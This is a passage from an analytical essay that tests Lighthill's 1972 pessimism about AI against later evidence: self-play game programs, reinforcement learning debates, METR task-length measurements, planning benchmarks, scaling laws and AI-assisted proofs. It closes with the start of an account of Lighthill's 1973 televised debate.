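The program tries B next because it has examined B much less than A, even though A has a better average. If the new position has a bad value of −0.65, B's average falls to 0.30 and its score to about 0.44, so the program returns to A. C's score slowly rises while the program tries the others, so the program may still try C later. This makes the method safer than discarding all but a few plausible moves at the start.

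The search also provides targets for training the network. In the example, the network gave A a probability of 60 per cent, but the search used 79 of its 100 trials on A. Training therefore moves the network's probability for A towards 79 per cent, and its estimate of the position's value towards the actual result of the game. As the network improves, the search becomes stronger and provides better targets for further training.

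After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also made a comparison that is more useful for Lighthill's argument, by training a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting the experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored some variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once, which suggests that it was not learning Go as people do.

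People still gave the program the rules, a method of scoring, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect play. They also based the network's design on work in image recognition. The program depended heavily on search as well. In a larger version, the network alone rated 3,055 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, while the network with search rated 5,185.

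### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. They trained a separate network for each game but kept almost all the settings the same, and did not use the symmetries of the Go board. AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, whose evaluation function descended from the kind Lighthill had described. People had chosen its features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and had set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

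*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the final results a year later. The program examined about 60 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its learned judgement made up for examining a thousand times fewer positions. It did not necessarily use less computing, because a large network needs far more arithmetic to evaluate each position, and AlphaZero ran on special chips for such networks.

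Stockfish's developers later adopted the other side's main idea, adding a small neural network in 2020 and removing the handcrafted evaluation in 2024. Version 18, from 2026, can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its developers can train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish still uses human ideas. Its team credits contributors with designing new network inputs that represent which pieces are under threat.

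So in chess and Go, people no longer have to supply the evaluation function, and their skill no longer limits how well a program can play. The claim that a program's knowledge comes from people also largely fails for AlphaZero, unless the rules of chess count as knowledge of how to play it well.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this pattern extends far beyond games. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then stalls. He argued that the breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which can use much more computing power as it becomes cheaper. His examples also include speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks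 replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges. He wanted programs that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

This is almost the reverse of Lighthill's conclusion. Lighthill saw that general methods failed without human knowledge and inferred that they would keep failing. Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to judge methods by the computers they have at the time. But cheaper computing alone would not have been enough. Exhaustive search was still hopeless in Go in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero succeeded because its designers had found a way to use computing power to guide the search.

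Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, that was close to Lighthill's view. He called the claim that learning systems succeed without human intelligence "sleight of hand", because people design the network, choose the training procedure and label the examples. For instance, engineers build the standard image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, because making a network learn this would be very wasteful. Brooks also objected to how much power these systems need. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20.

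Brooks is right that people remain involved, but their contribution has changed. Lighthill's argument against a general machine requires that contribution to be specific to each subject. A chess evaluation function meets this requirement, since it is useless for recognising cats, but the same network design can recognise cats, tumours and road signs. Labelled examples fit his argument better, because labelling a million road signs contributes nothing to the diagnosis of tumours.

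The essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) raises another difficulty. Chess has an exact definition of winning, but a company that wants a program to do its office work must first define good work and find a way to measure it. The essay also argues that Stockfish complicates Sutton's account of chess.

### The case from language models

Lighthill's argument is now strongest when applied to large language models, which learn first from human writing. Developers then usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. Specialists write further examples, set problems and decide what counts as a correct solution. People seem to supply the knowledge at every stage, and far more of it than DENDRAL used. A modern Lighthill could say that the model recombines human work at great speed and is less reliable than the programs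 of 1972.

Some of the people who did most to make game programs independent of human knowledge share this concern. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which was how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself, as Physics World reported. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton went further in an interview that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises as presenting his view that language models are "a dead end".

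Even so, language models are a counterexample to the claim that people must enter knowledge by hand, one subject at a time. A model can learn a rule about ketones from chemistry textbooks, so nobody has to interview a chemist and write the rule. The same training also covers law and cooking. This removes the bottleneck that held back expert systems, although the knowledge still came from people.

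A program that learns by imitating people can sometimes outperform them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on chess games by beginners rated no higher than 1,000. When they made the model choose its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500. Beginners make different mistakes, so their most common choice is often better than any one player's. If 101 players each choose correctly between two moves 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way.

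A week after their interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a different answer from Sutton's. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, with human text giving a model a starting point for learning by trial and error. AlphaGo also started by imitating human games, though AlphaGo Zero later showed that Go did not require this.

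### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes many solutions, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that received this training without any human examples of worked solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, including mathematics. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* overlooks this when it takes DeepSeek's results to show that a simple reward is sufficient for learning complex reasoning.

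Researchers therefore disagree about whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. They can test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raised the chance per attempt to 80 per cent, the model would seem to have gained a new ability when tested with a single attempt, even though the original model could already find the solution.

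In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. The training seemed to favour successful methods the models already had, while making them try fewer alternatives. An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues supported this interpretation. Rewarding one model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. The training apparently strengthened the model's useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so this result does not explain reinforcement learning in general.

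Other experiments found new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks that included logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues used invented operations on strings of letters, which could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They first taught it each operation, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in succession. It learned to apply longer sequences of operations than it had been trained on, but training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

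These findings are compatible. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for them. When the problems were too easy, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more consistent, and when they were far too hard, there were no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning can therefore build new skills, but usually out of parts the model has already learned, often from people.

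The distinction between adding an ability and bringing one out also becomes less clear for long tasks. If a solution has twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed more than once in three. The solution was arguably in the original model all along, but only in the sense that AlphaGo Zero's random network could by luck have played a perfect game. Lighthill thought that this task, finding a good path among a huge number of bad ones, required human intelligence.

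### Results that no person had found

The clearest evidence against a ceiling is a correct result that nobody knew, so it could not have been in the training data. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are an example from games, and Google DeepMind announced one from mathematics in 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs, runs the programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had been open problems.

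Much of the knowledge behind such discoveries still came from people. AlphaEvolve's models had learned programming and algebra from human work, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. But the same reasoning would deny human scientists credit for their discoveries. Lighthill's theory of jet noise started from equations of fluid motion that others had written down about a century earlier. He rearranged them to show how turbulence produces sound, and the theory is his because nobody had seen this in the equations before.

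These discoveries depended on a reliable way to check the results. A program can count multiplications or determine who has won a game of Go, but it is much harder to write one that recognises a good history essay or a wise policy. For such work, developers still rely heavily on human examples and ratings. A model might write a better essay than any of the people who trained it could, but if the raters cannot tell that it is better, their ratings will not train the model to do so again.

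## Does combinatorial growth still limit AI systems?

A program that learns how to guide its search can search much less, but larger problems still require more computation or data. They may need more steps, a longer answer, a wider search or more examples to learn from. Lighthill warned that this kind of growth would soon cancel any gain in computer power. Whether it does depends on which of these requirements is growing and on whether the system can check its work along the way.

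### Long chains of steps

Suppose a program has to complete *n* steps in a row, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing catches its mistakes. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

*p^n*

If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a hundred steps all succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

This decay is exponential, but a program whose steps are a thousand times less likely to fail can complete a chain about a thousand times longer with the same chance of success. In chess, by contrast, the search tree grows so quickly that a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two half-moves further.

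Checking helps even more. A program that could recognise and repeat every failed step would always finish, and a hundred steps would take about 101 attempts on average. Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches 90 per cent of failures and never rejects good work, about one step in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed. A hundred steps then succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and the success rate falls to 37 per cent only after about a thousand steps. Programs that write software can check their work by running tests. They can also go back and repair an earlier mistake, unless it is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

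The best-known measurements of how AI systems handle long tasks come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score, and normally runs each model six times on each task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

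The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like *p^n*. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

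The hypothesis predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord thought was within the margin of error. Human success fell more slowly than the hypothesis predicts as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 per cent at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes.

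Ord soon changed his mind about the AI agents. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task continues. If a task is *m* times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the predicted success rate is

*0.5^(m^k)*

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. When *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported that Hamilton had found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The formula gives these success rates:

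| Task length compared with the 50 per cent horizon | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On this curve, agents do much better on very long tasks than unchecked chains would, but worse on short ones. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant failure rate. Ord warned that these high-reliability figures are very uncertain. Compared with the Weibull, METR's type of curve fits slightly better and predicts a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long.

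The data do not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps by recovering from errors, because a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If half of all tasks had a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour and the other half a 90 per cent chance, an agent would succeed on half of the one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of the two-hour tasks, although its failure rate on any given task never changed. If every task had a 50 per cent chance of failure in each hour, it would succeed on only 25 per cent of the two-hour tasks. Ord had mentioned the possibility of such a mix in a footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that increases during a task. METR's results do suggest a mix of easy and hard tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always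 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao also tested whether the length of a task affects accuracy on its individual steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer tasks had longer lists in the prompt, and the longer lists seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The formula *p^n* can therefore overestimate the chance of success, because *p* may fall as *n* grows. However, the tasks were artificial, and the effect may be smaller in the strongest models.

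### How long are the tasks now?

In early 2025 METR found that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the second figure literally because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and by May it described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

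METR therefore added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from the new measurements and adds that they were also becoming harder to make. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

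The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

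Accumulating errors have not stopped progress on this kind of work. Task length grew from one hour to forty in less than two years, which would have been impossible if each extra hour had multiplied the effort needed. But METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, which also makes errors easy to repair. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long project that requires judgement could still fail because of an early mistake that nobody notices.

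### Puzzles that grow

Puzzles give researchers more control, because they can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them to test reasoning models. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has

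*2^n − 1*

moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two colours of checkers along a line, taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not reason at length first. They took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Both failed completely on large puzzles, and giving the reasoning models an algorithm to follow did not help. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write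 less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Many readers took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three objections:

- Some answers were too long for the limit. At ten tokens a move, for example, a complete solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens.
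- Some of the river puzzles had no solution. A boat for three people can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, so a model that failed these puzzles had done nothing wrong.
- The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. Crossing the river takes fewer moves but more thought.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, since no amount of intelligence can solve them. The objection about token limits explains less, because models also failed on towers whose solutions would have fitted within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter well before reaching it. The objection about difficulty is consistent with one of the study's own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk tower but failed to take three pairs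 across the river, which needs only 11. So the study found a weakness in the models of early 2025, but it did not separate the ability to find a solution from the ability to write out a very long one without error.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) separated the two abilities. It describes a system called MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves, all of them correct. MAKER used a separate call to a language model for each move, so the model did not have to keep track of a million-line answer. For each move, MAKER collected several answers and accepted one when that answer had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers with signs of confusion, such as excessive length.

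Suppose a model chooses the right move 99.8 per cent of the time. Without checks, it has practically no chance of making a million moves correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead is at most

*(0.002 / 0.998)^3*

or about 8 in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, this adds up to less than a 1 per cent chance of any error. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 500 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Most moves needed no more than the minimum number of votes. A few needed many more, which showed that the errors were not fully independent, and discarding suspicious answers helped with these.

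MAKER's designers gave the language model the strategy, and the model only had to apply it a million times, so the result does not show that a language model can carry out a large search. But many people thought the study by Shojaee and colleagues had shown that applying a given strategy that many times was impossible. The remaining growth is in the length of the answer, which doubles with each additional disk. At one move a second, a person who never made a mistake would need twelve days to move 20 disks.

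### Planning against classical programs

Planning competitions test something closer to the kind of search Lighthill had in mind. A planning problem lists some objects, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Shakey's STRIPS program worked on problems of this form, and researchers still use a notation derived from the one it used.

The number of states can grow extremely fast with the number of objects. If any of *n* objects can be related to any other, there are about *n²* possible facts, each of which may be true or false. Ten objects then allow up to 2^100 combinations, though the rules usually exclude most of them. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that a language model that writes a plan directly has to navigate this space implicitly, which is often not feasible with the limited computation of a single pass through the network. The alternative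 is to have the model translate the problem into formal notation and let a conventional planner search for the solution. Reasoning models partly avoid the difficulty because they make many passes and can write down intermediate states, but they still cannot list every state in a space of 2^100.

For several years, language models were very bad at planning, but they improved quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight fields, based on the 2023 International Planning Competition. A separate program checked every plan. The problems were much larger than those in earlier tests of language models, with up to 477 blocks in one field and plans of more than a thousand steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from Google,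 solved 245. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with random letters. This makes no difference to a conventional planner but deprives a language model of hints such as the word "truck". Each field had 45 problems:

| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
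| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 |

The results for each field are more informative than the totals. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, so the worker has to collect enough of them on the way, and anyone who realises this can solve the problem at any size. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, which takes at most two moves per block and almost no search. Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse, has no such shortcut. A box in a corner may be stuck for good, so the planner has to look ahead. The conventional program did better here, though it still solved fewer than half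 of the problems.

The model did well, then, mainly where it could replace the search with a simple method. This is a good way to avoid a combinatorial explosion, and people use it too. But it works only if such a method exists, and usually only if any valid plan will do. Finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid, and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

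Some of the failures have causes other than combinatorial growth. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms in a set of block-stacking problems while leaving the possible moves and the best plans unchanged. The language model's success rate fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. A simple exhaustive search could solve these problems, so their size cannot explain the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less, solving about 6 per cent fewer problems when the names were random. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the renaming, including Sokoban, but it also did nearly as well as before on the other four.

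This ability requires far more computing hardware. Scorpion Maidu ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and at most 30 minutes per problem, and it often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. The conventional planner is usually the better choice for a company that already has a formal description of its problem. The language model's advantage is that it can also work from an informal description.

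### Learning from examples

Modern systems avoid much of their search by learning, so a modern version of Lighthill's argument could move the explosion from search to learning. The mathematician Richard Bellman described the problem in 1957 and called it the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a program has to learn how some quantity depends on *d* others, and needs examples at ten values of each. One variable needs ten examples, two need a hundred, and *d* need

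*10^d*

Even a black-and-white picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 variables, so no collection could contain more than a negligible fraction of the possible pictures.

A more careful analysis gives a similar result. If all that is known about the quantity is that it never changes too abruptly, halving the program's worst error takes about 2^*d* times as many examples, where *d* is the number of variables. That is four times as many for two variables and about a million times as many for twenty.

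Neural networks nevertheless recognise pictures with far more than twenty variables, because real data have structure. Almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. Photographs of a face differ in a limited number of ways, such as lighting, angle and expression, and changing any of these alters thousands of pixels together. In 2021 Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, vary in only about 26 to 43 independent directions, although each has around 150,000 pixel values.

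This cannot be the whole explanation, since 2^26 is still about 67 million. Another reason is that many complicated relationships consist of simple parts. If a quantity depends on eight variables with ten possible values each, learning it generally requires 100 million examples. But suppose the variables combine in pairs, the four results combine in pairs, and the last two results combine to give the answer. The program then has to learn only seven relationships with two variables each, or about 700 values. In 2017 Tomaso Poggio and colleagues showed that networks with many layers can exploit this kind of structure, while networks with a single layer generally cannot. Pictures seem to have this structure, because edges form shapes and shapes form objects. Sentences and computer programs seem to have it too.

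The curse therefore applies fully only to data that lacks this structure, like a secret code designed to look random. Learning programs have no general way around it, but people rarely need to solve such problems.

Learning still has steeply diminishing returns. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power, roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent −0.05. Such regularities are called scaling laws. Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 per cent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power.

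Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed law in 2022:

*L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters in the network and *D* the number of tokens of training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never completely predictable. For a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum. Making both the network and the text ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing and halves the excess to about 0.12. Halving it again would take about a hundred times more.

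This is the nearest modern equivalent of Lighthill's remark that more computer power soon brings little benefit. But a scaling law is much less severe than a combinatorial explosion. In a full chess search, each further half-move multiplies the computation by 35, and reaching the end of a game takes a great many half-moves. Under the scaling law, each hundredfold increase in computing power brings a real and fairly predictable improvement.

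A small improvement in prediction can also make a model much more useful. Halving the error rate at each step roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, which may partly explain why METR's horizons have grown so fast while the loss has fallen so slowly. Researchers have also found better training methods, which improve results without more computing.

The supply of text is a harder limit. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have produced roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. That is about two hundred times the 1.4 trillion in the example, so developers can increase their training text tenfold twice but not a third time. They increasingly rely on problems with checkable answers, for which a model can produce its own training material.

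### Theorem proving

Theorem proving was Lighthill's clearest case of a field that combinatorial explosion had defeated. The programs he knew derived true statements, but nearly all of them were useless. If 50 inferences are possible at every step, a 20-step proof is one of about 10^34 sequences. The search is harder in serious mathematics, where a proof may depend on a new definition or an intermediate result that is not on any list of possible steps.

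Learned guidance and dividing proofs into parts have made the search manageable. A model trained on mathematics can estimate which steps are promising, much as AlphaZero's network does for moves in chess. If one of the two steps it ranks highest is always right, the 10^34 sequences shrink to about a million. Dividing the proof into four intermediate results that take five steps each leaves at most 4 × 2^5, or 128, sequences to check, provided that a person or program has found the right intermediate results.

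The remaining ingredient is proof checking. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already accepted. The mathematician Kit Yates, writing about a proof announced that day, explained that this is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing (*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). A checker stops errors from accumulating, so even a very long proof can be reliable. It also provides a reward for training. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs in Lean and reinforcing the steps that worked, helped to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

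The results of 2026 went far beyond school competitions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. The proof also covers a more general version of it and, Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

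The AI system had human help with the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler mathematical setting and guided the search towards one in which two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge therefore helped choose where to search, using an expert's judgement about this one problem rather than a set of rules that programmers had prepared in advance.

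People cannot follow the proof either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have learned little so far about why. This is a new kind of growth problem, in which a computer can check an argument that is too long for any person to read.

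Another result by Claude, from October 2026, directly concerns how computing time grows with the size of a problem. It gave faster methods for two problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, which takes about *n²* steps by the standard method. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n³*. Researchers had found only slight improvements in decades, and many had come to assume that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

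The proof shows how an apparent barrier can be overcome. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network. They took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard, because a fast method for it would also speed up two problems that nobody could speed up. Claude found a faster method for a lopsided version of the triangle question, and the same conversions then produced faster methods for both original problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic formulas, without success.

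The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The result matters because it showed that a widely accepted limit did not exist. Lighthill's argument also relied on the belief that a kind of growth was unavoidable because able people had failed to avoid it, but their failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

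These successes do not make the hardest problems easy in general. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis solves a single problem, however large the search that led to it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that their method does not help with satisfiability, the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. In the worst case, every known method for the general problem still takes time that roughly doubles with each additional statement. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

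## Is the general-purpose robot a mirage?

A program can search very well and still do only one job. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that a general-purpose program, able to solve problems over a wide field as people do, was as remote as ever. A year later, on television, he defended the stronger claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage.

### The debate at the Royal Institution

From 1971 to 1975 the BBC and the Royal Institution, a scientific society in London, put on a series of debates called *Controversy*. As Cole (2017) describes the format, a speaker defended a contentious thesis in the Institution's lecture theatre against a panel of opponents, and the audience could also take part. The subjects ranged from nuclear power to racial differences in IQ tests. The chemist Sir George Porter chaired Lighthill's programme, and the panellists were Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, by then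 professor of neuropsychology at Bristol.

The exact dates of the debate and its broadcast are uncertain. The University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* gives June 1973 for the debate. McCarthy's computer file of notes for it is dated 22 June, so if he wrote them beforehand, the debate took place in the last days of the month. The BBC cut the recording before broadcasting it, probably in late summer or autumn. The series was on air by early September, when the television critic Clive James reviewed another episode in *Two sides to the truth*.

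The proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage went further than Lighthill's report. It implied that such a robot could never be built, while the report had doubted general systems only for the twentieth century. The BBC's listing for *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage* describes Lighthill as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence by using computers, "even the very largest".

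### Lighthill's case

The report gives three reasons for doubting that general machines were on the way. The most concrete was the trouble researchers were having with robot hands and eyes. Lighthill wrote that reports from centres around the world were "all disenchanting". Some able people had joined the work as a long shot, but had since found even simple tasks unexpectedly hard and saw negligible hope of approaching human standards.

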